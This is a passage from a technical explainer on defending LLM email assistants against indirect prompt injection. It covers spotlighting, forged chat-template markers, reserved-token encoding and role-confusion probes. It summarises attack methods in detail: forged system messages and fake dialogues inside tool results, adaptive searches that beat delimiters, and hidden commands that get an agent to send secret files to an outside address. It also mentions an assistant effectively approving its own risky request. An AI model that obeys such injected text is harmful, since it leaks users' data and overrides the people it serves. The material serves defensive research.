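- `Tea & cake` means that nothing escaped the text or that something decoded it afterwards.
- `Tea &amp; cake` means that one layer of escaping is still on.
- `Tea &amp;amp; cake` means that two layers are on.

The test should cover the sender's name and the subject line as well as the body. Semantic Kernel's automatic encoding used to apply only to plain strings, according to Microsoft's *Encoding Changes for Template Arguments in Semantic Kernel* (2025). If a developer passed in an email as one object with several fields, the fields went in unescaped and without a warning. The framework now stops with an error, and the developer has to encode each field by hand and turn off automatic encoding for that object. This is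 safer, but a field added later, such as one for attachment names, will still go in unescaped if the developer forgets to encode it.

### Four ways to label an email

With labelling, the application marks the whole email as outside text instead of disarming particular characters. The system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in anything marked that way. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) named this family of methods spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*.

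Here is the same harmless line under each method, with the 2024 results for summarising documents with GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Method | What the model receives | Attack success | Cost in task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | `Tea & cake at noon` | 50 to 60% | None |
| Fixed delimiters | `<<Tea & cake at noon>>` | About half of that | Not measured |
| Random delimiters | `q7Vt2 Tea & cake at noon q7Vt2` | Not measured | Not measured |
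| A sign between words | `Tea^&^cake^at^noon` | 3.1% | None found on four benchmarks |
| Whole text in Base64 | `VGVhICYgY2FrZSBhdCBub29u` | 0.0% | Severe for GPT-3.5 Turbo, slight for GPT-4 |

Base64 is a standard way to write any data with 64 ordinary characters. Large models can read it without running code, but GPT-3.5 Turbo often made mistakes decoding it, so Hines and colleagues recommended it only for the strongest models of the time.

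The attack in these tests was easy to defend against. Each of 1,000 synthetic documents told the model to drop its task and print a single keyword, and nobody adapted the documents to the defence. An adaptive attacker who knows the fixed delimiters can forge them, as the paper acknowledges and as HiddenLayer did with Cursor's tag. Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters for this reason.

If the application puts a sign wherever there is a space, text without spaces goes unmarked, so it is better to insert the sign at random points between tokens. The sign also mustn't occur in legitimate email. Hines and colleagues suggest a private-use Unicode character, which the application can delete from the email before marking it.

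An encoding can even help the attacker. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker who knows that the application uses ROT13 can send an instruction already in ROT13, which the application will then turn into plain English. Base64 is much harder to misuse this way.

### Delimiters that an attacker can guess

A random delimiter removes the obvious weakness of a fixed one, provided it is unpredictable. If the application draws k characters at random from a set of N, an attacker has a one in N^k chance of guessing the delimiter on each attempt. With five characters from the 62 letters and digits, that is about one in 900 million. Adding a sixth character barely lengthens the prompt and makes a correct guess 62 times less likely.

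Random strings may not be the clearest labels for a model, though. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) compared 100 separators, then refined the best with an automated search. Long separators with repeated symbols and a plain word such as BEGIN resisted injection best. For each request, the paper's defence picks a separator at random from a pool of this kind.

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) notes that the pool of separators is in a public code repository, so attackers can prepare for every one. They may also get the model to reveal a separator in one reply and use it in a later request. The mail assistant, for example, could leak one by quoting too much of its prompt in a reply to the stranger. The paper proposes generating a new separator for each request. A developer could presumably get both advantages by combining a readable word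 with a fresh random code.

Choi and colleagues replaced the numbers that identify buttons on a web page with random six-character codes. Attacks without the right code failed every time on all six models, while attacks with it succeeded in 60 to 100% of cases. The codes gave protection only while they stayed secret, so they shouldn't appear in logs that outsiders can see or in anything the assistant sends.

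### How labelling has fared since 2024

Labelling still helps against attacks that aren't designed to get around it. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that work in a computer's terminal, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) put delimiters around everything the agent read and named the type of source, such as a file. This reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 25.7% on a subset of tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them. The share of tasks completed also fell, by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 18.3 for Gemma-3-12B.

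A plain instruction not to obey injected text worked better than the delimiters, cutting the rate to 14.3%. In 2024, Hines and colleagues found that such an instruction made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the improvement may come from newer models being better at following instructions, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure. INFUSE used the same attacks with and without each defence, so its figures don't show what would happen if an attacker copied the delimiters.

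Google DeepMind tested an adaptive attacker on a setup much like the mail assistant. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) marked untrusted text by inserting a special token after every eight characters. They used three automated methods to search for a calendar invitation that would make Gemini 2.0 leak the user's passport number. The best attacks developed against an undefended model succeeded against the marked version in 13%, 18% and 75% of cases. Those developed against the marked version itself succeeded in 65%, 82% and 82%.

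*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider gap on AgentDojo. Spotlighting held some fixed attacks to a success rate of about 1%, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Shi and colleagues also studied why the marks work, which Hines and colleagues had said they didn't clearly understand. The marks seem to help mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's text, which makes the model less likely to treat it as an instruction. If so, they should help less in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a whole word and there is little to break up. A company that receives mail in those languages should test the marks separately on that mail.

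The marks roughly doubled the number of tokens in the untrusted text, which usually added only 100 to 200 tokens per prompt. In tests on the older Gemini 1.5, they barely changed the quality of summaries of ordinary mail. With the smaller version of that model, the share of empty replies rose from 8% to 68% under one of the attacks, but did not rise significantly for honest mail. An empty reply meant that the attack had failed but the user got nothing, so the application needs a standard message for such cases.

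Microsoft (2025) still uses spotlighting, including random delimiters, but classes it as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to work but does not rule them out. The company combines it with detectors and firm limits on what its assistants can do.

The position of a warning may matter more than the marks around the email. Shi and colleagues put a warning against exposing private information at the end of the prompt, after the untrusted text, and their best adaptive attack succeeded only 11% of the time. A stronger search might well find an attack that succeeds more often. The warning can also get in the way of honest users, because an employee may want the assistant to send a passport number to the company's travel agent.

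## Keeping reserved tokens out of untrusted text

Escaping and labelling both change the characters in the prompt, which the tokenizer then turns into ids. An attacker can choose the text of an email, but the defender has some control over which ids it becomes, because the conversion runs in software on the server. This control matters most for forged chat markers, which can make an injection several times more effective.

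### How much a forged template adds

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) wrapped ordinary injections for AgentDojo and InjecAgent in a copy of the target model's chat template. They put an attention-grabbing opening line in a forged system message and the request in a forged user message. They kept the wording the same, so the template accounts for the difference in results. According to the paper's ICLR 2026 listing, plain injections succeeded in an average of 5.18% of AgentDojo cases, and those in a forged template succeeded in 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the averages were 15.13% for plain injections and 45.90% for the forged template.

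Those averages cover six open models, which differed a great deal:

| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged template | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
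| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |

Testing only with plain injections can make a model seem safer than it is. gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5 looked almost immune to plain injections but failed often when the same request came in a forged template. On InjecAgent, forging the template raised the attack success rate least for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because Grok-2's template has only a light separator between speakers, so a forged one has little effect.

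The attack also makes the model complete fewer of the user's own tasks. Qwen3-235B completed 80.7% of the AgentDojo tasks without an injection, 50.9% with a plain injection in the data, and 28.3% with a forged template.

A template also lets an attacker fake a whole conversation inside one tool result. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which an assistant gradually agrees to the attacker's request. On average across the two benchmarks, these dialogues succeeded 13.8% of the time with plain role labels and 45.6% of the time with the target model's own markers.

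The attacker doesn't need to know the target's template, because a guess at the format can be good enough. Chang and colleagues tried the templates of seven open model families on three closed models, whose formats are not public. On AgentDojo, each closed model was most vulnerable to the template of an open model from the same company. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 6.4% with plain text to 40.1% with the gpt-oss template, and on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0% with Grok-2's. On Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose only from 8.2% to 10.3% with Gemma's template, and five of the other templates were less successful than plain text. These closed models are old now, so the exact rates matter less than the general result.

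Defences in the prompt did little to stop template attacks. On Qwen3-235B and Grok-3, Chang and colleagues tested warning the model about injections, putting delimiters around tool results, and repeating the user's request after each result. With any one of these defences in place, template attacks still succeeded more often than a plain injection did against the undefended model. A plausible reason is that a forged marker appears to end the untrusted passage, so a warning about that passage no longer seems to cover the text that follows.

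*ChatInject* can't show which property of the markers makes them effective. Chang and colleagues used the models through a hosted service, where they couldn't see the token ids. When they replaced characters in the markers with look-alikes, the success rate on Qwen3-235B fell to exactly the rate for plain text, but look-alikes change both the characters and the ids, so either change could have caused the drop.

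### One marker, two encodings

A tokenizer with reserved tokens first searches the text for strings on a list of added tokens and replaces each match with that token's id. It then passes the remaining text to the ordinary algorithm, usually byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from small pieces and merges them into longer ones that are common in text.

The tokenizer's first stage turns an im_start marker in an email into one reserved id. If the tokenizer skips that stage, the same twelve characters become six ordinary tokens in Qwen3. Both sequences decode to the same text. The request, the email and the server's log also look the same either way, so a developer who inspects only the text can't tell which ids the model received.

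Software can also refuse the text altogether, which gives three possible treatments of a marker. The common libraries have different defaults.

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option called `split_special_tokens`, which is off by default. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation page, the start-of-sequence marker, written as a letter s in angle brackets, is one token with the option off and three with it on. Willison dates the option to August 2023 and shows that turning it on changes the assistant marker in Microsoft's Phi-3 model from the single id 32001 to six ordinary ids.

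By default, OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, stops with an error when the text contains a special token. Special tokens "can be used to trick a model into doing something we don't want", according to comments in a copy of the library's code hosted by GeneNetwork. If the developer sets `disallowed_special` to an empty tuple, the library encodes the text as ordinary tokens. In an example from a newer copy on the package host Gemfury, the endoftext marker becomes the single id 50256 when encoded as a special token and seven ids when encoded as ordinary text. Setting `allowed_special` to "all" turns every marker into its reserved id, so developers should not use that setting on untrusted text, such as an email from a stranger.

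Raising an error on reserved markers keeps forged ones out, but it also blocks legitimate text. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on a forum for Sourcegraph's coding assistant, krzysztop asked how to use the assistant on a repository of lessons about language models. The assistant had rejected the lesson files because they contained the markers, and krzysztop was told that this was a deliberate guardrail against prompt injection. A mail assistant with the same guardrail would fail on an ordinary email about chat templates, and a stranger could stop it from summarising the inbox by sending an email that contains a marker.

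Encoding the text as ordinary tokens avoids both problems. Torchtune, PyTorch's library for fine-tuning models, encodes all the text this way and then adds the real start and end tokens as numbers. No string in the text can produce those tokens, because the software never looks for them there. Mistral AI uses control tokens, its name for reserved tokens, instead of instruction markers encoded as part of the text, and lists protection against prompt injection among its reasons.

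### What serving software does by default

A developer who runs an open model usually relies on a serving engine to call the tokenizer, and the engine's default may be unsafe. Zhan and colleagues put six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results on vLLM 0.11.0, and all of them reached the model as reserved ids. The vLLM crash caused by image placeholders has a similar origin. According to *CVE-2026-44222*, an entry in the security company Rapid7's vulnerability database, vLLM "interpreted as control" text that merely spelled special tokens. It is unclear whether the fix for the crash changed how vLLM treats other markers, so the developer should test the installed version.

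llama.cpp, an engine people often use to run models on their own computers, has a similar default in at least one place. Its server can tokenize text on request, and the `parse_special` setting for that function defaults to true, according to a copy of a code change on GitLink.

Switching these settings on or off for the whole prompt doesn't help once the application has used the chat template to combine the system prompt, the employee's question and the stranger's email into one string. If the tokenizer recognises markers, it also recognises the forged ones. If it doesn't, it breaks up the genuine markers too, and the model receives a conversation without its normal structure. The correct setting for each piece of text depends on where it came from, and the combined string doesn't record this. In 2024, Willison thought Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates should handle this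 correctly but wanted confirmation.

llama.cpp's documentation for its template engine describes a way to keep the information, called input marking. Each string carries a flag that records whether it came from user input. The template then produces a list of pieces with their flags instead of one plain string, so the server can recognise markers in the template's pieces and encode the email as ordinary text. The feature works only if the developer activates it and the server acts on the flags.

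There are also cases in which input marking changes or loses information:

- If the template builds a marker out of the role name in a message, the engine treats the role name as user input, and the marker doesn't work.
- If the template adds a space before a message, the tokenizer encodes the space separately, although the model may have learned to expect it joined to the first word.
- If a template function joins several strings into one, the engine flags the result as input only when all the strings were input. A mixture of trusted and untrusted text would therefore lose its flag. Simple concatenation avoids this because it keeps the pieces separate.

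### Testing the ids with the text held fixed

Zhan and colleagues measured how much a forged marker's reserved id adds to an attack's success. They ran four open models themselves, which let them choose the token ids directly. In each test, the model received a user's task and a tool result containing an injection. The attack succeeded if the model's next output called the tool the attacker wanted. They used 400 InjecAgent cases in which that tool did direct harm and 400 in which it stole data.

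The forged block closed the tool result, opened a system message with the attacker's instruction and then reopened a user message. Encoding this block as ordinary tokens instead of reserved ids makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and unusual tokenization can affect a model by itself. A simple comparison of the two encodings therefore couldn't show whether a weaker attack was due to the missing reserved ids or the extra tokens.

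To rule this out, the researchers added a control that they call Matched. It keeps the reserved ids but splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into smaller pieces, until the prompt has exactly as many tokens as the version with split markers. Matched and Split therefore have the same characters and the same number of tokens, and differ in whether the forged markers keep their reserved ids. The difference in attack success rate (ASR) between them is the identity gap:

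Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

For direct harm on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded in 97.8% of the Matched cases and 39.7% of the Split cases. The identity gap, the difference between these two rates, is about 58 percentage points.

The full results also include the same injection with plain role labels instead of template markers. "Reserved" refers to the forged block as a default tokenizer would encode it.

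| Model | Attack | Plain labels | Reserved | Matched | Split | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 27.2% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 |
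| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 76.9% | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since Matched was always within 1.7 points of Reserved. The large gaps on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS therefore come from the reserved ids. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the split template did even worse than plain labels, so an attacker facing this defence would do better without the markers.

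These gaps are unlikely to be noise. The models' outputs varied a little between runs even with randomness set to zero, because the serving engine groups requests differently each time. Zhan and colleagues therefore ran every combination three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. All eight gaps passed except the one for data stealing on Qwen3-8B. They also tried putting the control's extra tokens right next to the marker instead of at the start of the tool result. The large gaps remained, though on Llama-3.1 the gap for direct harm fell to 44 points when the extra tokens came just after the marker.

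### Why Qwen3-8B is different

On Qwen3-8B, most of the attack's strength came from the spelling of the markers. Capitalising one letter in each split marker cut the success rate for direct harm by 39 points, without changing the number of tokens or the marker's general shape. On the other models, including the larger Qwen3-32B, the same edit changed the rate by less than 10 points in either direction.

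The model's reasoning explains much of this. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the direct-harm test with reasoning switched off, the attack success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8% with split markers but rose slightly with reserved ids. The identity gap between the two widened from 8 to 50 points. On Qwen3-32B, it widened from about 18 to 35 points.

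A reserved id seems to let a forged message trigger an action without further reasoning by the model. With ordinary tokens, the model has to infer from the text that a new message has begun, and reasoning helps it reach that wrong conclusion. Turning reasoning off would still be a poor defence, because the attack worked in more than a third of cases without it, and a mail assistant that doesn't reason may do its real job worse.

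The arrangement of the forged block also matters. In another arrangement, a fake assistant message first reported that the tool call had succeeded, and a fake user message then gave the instruction. On Qwen3-8B, this attack succeeded in about 94% of direct-harm cases whether or not the markers had reserved ids, so changing the encoding would not have helped. On Llama-3.1, the success rates with and without reserved ids differed by 55 points.

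### What gives the reserved token its authority

To find the source of this effect, Zhan and colleagues left the tokens in place and replaced only their vectors at the marker positions. They ran this test on all 510 direct-harm cases in InjecAgent.

| Vector at the marker positions | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own reserved vector | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| The vector of a different reserved token | 86.9% | 96.1% |
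| The vector of a similar ordinary token | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| The average vector of the marker's ordinary pieces | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| No replacement, with the marker split into ordinary tokens | 78.2% | 39.8% |

On both models, the attack worked about as well with a different reserved token, although the replacement tokens are normally used for other purposes, such as marking the end of a text. On Llama-3.1, an ordinary token's vector also restored the attack in full, so the effect isn't exclusive to reserved tokens. An attacker can't send vectors in an email, but this result suggests that keeping reserved ids away from a model may not be enough.

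Assistant training seems to produce this authority. Zhan and colleagues compared three assistant models with their base versions, which had been trained only to continue text. Base models haven't learned when to end a turn, so the researchers couldn't count completed attacks. Instead, they compared each model's raw scores (logits) for naming the attacker's tool and the user's tool, and computed the identity gap from the difference.

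In every pair, the gap was larger in the assistant version than in the base model. It rose from 0.15 to 7.82 for Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 for Qwen3-8B and from −2.60 to 0.33 for Seed-OSS-36B. The gap did not clearly favour the reserved markers in any base model, and it favoured the split markers in two.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that reserved markers appear in assistant training only where a new message begins, so the model can learn to treat a marker's vector as a sign that a new instruction is coming. A forged marker with the same vector would then have the same effect. This explanation fits the results, but three pairs of models are a small sample, and the size of the change varied widely.

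### Why an earlier study found no effect

Before this work, Deng and colleagues had compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B and concluded that the reserved ids made no difference. They measured the probability that the model would choose the attacker's tool, which fell from 100.00% to 99.99% when they split the markers into single characters.

Zhan and colleagues used that measure on their own cases and got nearly the same result, a fall of 0.14 points. But splitting the markers in the same way cut the rate of completed attacks on Qwen3-8B by 54 points. The probability was above 99% in every case the measure covered, so it could stay close to its maximum while the attack became much less successful. On Llama-3.1, where it had more room to fall, the probability dropped from 95.5% to 55.7%.

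The probability measure also starts from a partly written tool call and covers only which tool comes next, so it can't detect when the model would have called no tool. To find out whether a defence works, a developer should let the model finish its response and count the tool calls it makes.

Deng and colleagues also restricted their sample to cases in which the forged template worked and a plain injection failed. This doesn't explain the disagreement, because when Zhan and colleagues applied the same restriction, the gap for direct harm on Qwen3-8B rose from 8.1 to 12.8 points.

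### Smaller gaps in longer tasks

InjecAgent tests only one response, but the mail assistant may make several tool calls before it finishes. Zhan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if it achieves the attacker's goal. The identity gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B across 409 pairs of user tasks and attacks.

These gaps are smaller partly because the undefended attack succeeds less often. In the banking tasks on Llama-3.1, splitting the markers cut the success rate from 22.5% to 6.7%, a reduction of about 70%. Splitting helped less in the workspace tasks, which involve email and are most like the mail assistant's. The gap there was 5.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 0.5 on Qwen3-32B, and the undefended attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases.

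### The tool markers that the setting misses

Turning on `split_special_tokens` for untrusted text still leaves many tool-protocol markers intact, because configurations often don't declare them special. tiktoken's `disallowed_special` has the same limitation.

In their audit of 400 popular chat models, Zhan and colleagues encoded each added token's string with the option off and then with it on. If the string was encoded as a single id both times, the option didn't work for that token. They then checked that someone could introduce the id by writing the string in a message.

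In the 33 of 67 configurations with this gap, the option missed 1 to 19 tool-protocol tokens, with a median of 4. These counts include reasoning markers, because a forged marker can make text look like the model's own reasoning.

The option misses six tokens in Qwen3, including the tool_response tag that separates the stranger's email from the employee's question in the mail assistant's prompt. It misses 10 in GLM-4.5, 13 in DeepSeek-V3.1, and none in Llama-3.1, Llama-3.3 or the gpt-oss models. In four of the 400 models, it leaves even a role marker intact.

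Attackers can exploit this gap. Zhan and colleagues built a forged block entirely from tool markers that the option misses. The block ended the current tool result and opened a false second one. On the four models they tested, it did 9 to 20 points better with reserved ids than with ordinary tokens. It did 18 to 51 points worse than a forged system message, but a false tool result can do damage without containing instructions. In the mail assistant, it could make part of a stranger's email look like a separate message from a colleague.

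### An encoder that covers every marker

A developer who finds that the option misses some tokens might call the tokenizer's BPE component directly to bypass the matching stage. This also skips the steps that prepare text for BPE, so the output loses spaces at the start of the text and accents stored as separate characters, and an emoji produces no tokens. These faults cause no errors and are easy to miss, because the developer will probably test the code on chat markers, which contain only plain English letters and punctuation and come out correctly.

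Zhan and colleagues describe an encoder that avoids both mistakes. For the mail assistant, it would work like this:

1. The application keeps the email separate from the system prompt, the template's markers and the employee's question until after tokenization.
2. The developer makes a second copy of the tokenizer and removes every added token from its matching stage, including those that the configuration doesn't declare special. The copy keeps all the text preparation and the BPE rules.
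3. The original tokenizer encodes the trusted text, and the copy encodes the email. The application joins the resulting ids in the right order and sends them to the model.

The last step has to send token ids to the serving engine instead of text. If the application turned the finished sequence back into a string, the engine would tokenize it again and could encode the forged markers as reserved ids.

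The developer should check that the email's ids include no reserved or added ones and decode to exactly the original text. The test emails should contain accents, emoji and leading spaces as well as markers. The developer should also check that the genuine markers around the email still have their proper ids.

Some vocabularies need a further change. In Moonshot's Kimi K2, the ids of five tool markers are in the ordinary vocabulary, so BPE can produce them even without the matching stage. For such cases, Zhan and colleagues' encoder compares the possible ways to divide the email into tokens, excludes any that use a reserved id, and picks the one with the fewest tokens from the rest. At least one always remains because the vocabulary has a token for every byte.

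The encoder has very little effect on honest users. An email without marker text gets the same ids from both tokenizers, and the encoder changed none of 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo. Encoding the parts separately added at most one token to a prompt. In a test on 57 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the model completed 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it. That difference is within the noise, and the test was too small to detect a loss of less than about 14 points, but a large loss is unlikely because the ids nearly always stay the same.

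An email that quotes a marker gets different ids, as intended. The encoder keeps the quoted text instead of deleting the marker, as some filters do, so the assistant can still summarise a legitimate email about chat templates.

These defenses require control of the tokenizer. A company that uses a hosted model through a text-only API depends on the provider for them. It can ask how the provider encodes markers in tool results, and whether the protection covers tool markers as well as role markers.

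### Results against an attacker who adapts

After the reserved ids are removed, an attacker can still try other strings in place of the original markers. Zhan and colleagues compared two such attackers on direct-harm cases, with every reserved marker encoded as ordinary text. One used the best of six substitutes chosen in advance. The other searched for the best substitute on one set of cases, and the researchers tested it on another.

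| Model | No defence | Encoder, best of six fixed substitutes | Encoder, best substitute after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The encoder looks like a strong defence against the fixed substitutes for three of the four models, but the search removed most of that protection. The search tried fewer than 140 candidates per model, so an attacker may not need much funding to run one.

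The mail assistant should still use the encoder. It adds almost no overhead and removes the advantage of copying a model's public template, which is the easiest version of the attack. But the model has learned to give authority to more than its reserved tokens, and the tokenizer can't undo that training. Even text with no markers can gain some authority through its style and wording.

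## Testing whether the model knows who is speaking

If the mail assistant's server encodes every email correctly, nothing a stranger types can produce a reserved id. The model can then identify every speaker with the safe rule, which is to read the role name after the last reserved token that opened a message. In Qwen's format, the model must also look for the tool_response tag.

Models don't reliably follow this rule. Ye and colleagues use the term role confusion for the error in which a model internally treats text as coming from the wrong role. If the mail assistant makes this error, it gives the stranger's paragraph the authority of the employee's request, even though every genuine marker is in the right place.

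### The safe rule is easy to compute

The rule might simply be too hard for a neural network. Edelman and colleagues ruled this out by designing a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, that follows it with only two layers. The first layer records, at each token, whether a start marker came just before it. The second layer decides which role name to read by giving each position j in the stream a score:

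S(j) = κj + β(n + r + ηf)

Here n is 1 if the token at position j is the word "user" or "tool", r is 1 if a genuine start marker comes just before it, and f is 1 if a forged one does. Each is 0 otherwise. The weight β is large and κ is small, so the layer picks the position with the highest value in the brackets, or the latest of these positions if there is a tie. η sets how much a forged marker counts.

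If η is 0, a role name after a genuine marker scores about 2β and one after a forged marker about β. The paper proves that the network then identifies the true speaker in any conversation up to a chosen length. If η is 1, both score about 2β, and the network picks the forged role name because it comes later. On conversations without forged markers, the two networks compute the same numbers, so training on such conversations can't favour the safe network, the one with η = 0.

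With other weights, the same network ignores markers and judges by content. The three rules differ only under attack:

| How the network finds the speaker | Normal conversation | Text in another role's style | Forged markers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From style and content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| From any marker, real or forged | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
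| From reserved tokens only | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The entries for style and content hold with high probability, not certainty, because they depend on which words happen to occur.

### Reading the role from inside the model

Ye and colleagues used a linear probe to see which role a model assigns to a passage. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token before producing its output.

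To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text and made five copies of each, with each copy wrapped in the markers of a different role: system, user, assistant, tool or the model's own reasoning. The copies had the same words, so the probe could learn only what the markers did to the hidden states. A probe trained on real conversations could learn the style and ignore the markers, because users' messages tend to sound like requests and tool results tend to look like data. The paper calls the probability that the probe gives to the user role "Userness", and names the others similarly.

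The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with the open model gpt-oss-20b. They prepared it with the correct markers, with no markers, and with everything wrapped in user markers. These are the average probabilities that the probe gave to each text's original role:

| Text | Correct markers | No markers | All marked as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |
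| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The model's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the markers barely changed the scores. When the model's reasoning and answers were marked as user text, they still scored only 2% and 1% for Userness. The probe had learned from markers alone, so its response to style suggests that style and markers produce much the same signal inside the model, and that style produces it more strongly.

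One conversation is thin evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 conversations and four open models. This time they put the users' messages inside tool markers, which is close to what happens when a stranger's email addresses the mail assistant:

| Model | Userness in user markers | Userness in tool markers | Toolness in tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
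| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool markers did lower Userness in every model, so they aren't completely ignored, but they should have brought it close to zero.

Some of the high Userness in these percentages could come from the probe rather than the model, because the probe has to choose among the roles it was given, and its training included no text that sounded like one role but carried another's markers. Edelman and colleagues, who tried to reuse probes of this kind, call them an inconsistent tool. The best reply to this objection is that Userness predicts what the model does next.

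### From perceived role to obedience

Ye and colleagues wrote 212 short templates around one fixed command, which told an agent to send a file of secrets to an outside address. In 73 of them, they stated in plain words who had written the command. In another 42 they borrowed message headers from other models' chat formats, in 67 they varied the spacing, capitals or layout of such headers, and in 30 they gave no role. They hid the resulting texts in Wikipedia pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise, and measured Userness on the command alone, without the template.

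Simply claiming to be the user worked. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

Userness predicted whether an attack succeeded even after controlling for the claimed role. In a logistic regression that included both, Userness had a coefficient of 6.01, so an increase of 10 percentage points multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8, whatever the claimed role. At equal Userness, attacks that claimed to come from the user still had about 2.3 times the odds of success of those that claimed to come from the assistant, so the probe misses part of the effect. All these attempts used one command and one fairly small model.

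The paper also found that text imitating a model's own reasoning can gain the trust that the model gives to that reasoning.

Role confusion can happen without an attacker. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. In an agent that needs the user's permission for risky actions, the model could in effect approve its own request.

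An internal signal can predict behaviour without causing it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested for causation by editing hidden states. They found a direction in the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B that separates commands to carry out from commands that are part of a text to summarise. They took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and copied only the part of the hidden state along that direction from one prompt to the other. At layers 8 to 16 this never changed the model's choice of tool, although the command's role could already be read from the hidden state there. At layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82 to 98% of cases.

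A role signal can influence a model's actions, but a probe that detects the signal accurately doesn't show whether or where it influences them. In separate tests on attacks, edits worked best in the kind of source they came from and transferred poorly to other kinds.

Position is another cue. Ye and colleagues moved gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt to the 100th token of a scrambled conversation, with its markers intact, and its average score for the system role was only 5%. Unmarked text at the start scored close to 100%. The effect of position on behaviour varies between models. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model usually followed the later lines, but gpt-oss, when it acted, usually followed the policy.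 The mail assistant's developer should therefore check whether the model still obeys the ban on sending documents after a long email thread, and repeat the check when changing models.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models contradictory system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of the conflicts, yet a probe could detect from its hidden states how it was resolving them. This complicates Ye and colleagues' view that models disobey the hierarchy because of a failure of perception, since some models may detect a conflict and still follow the wrong instruction.

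### Comparing the stranger with the real user

An attack success rate depends both on whether the model mistakes the attacker for the user and on whether it would do the task for anyone. A model that does not forward a security code to an outside address may have identified the request as coming from a stranger's email. It might also refuse the same request from anyone because it looks suspicious, or it may just be bad at the task.

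Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish perceiving a role from memorising attacks. Memorising attacks gives a model good scores on fixed benchmarks but little protection against a request that looks normal.

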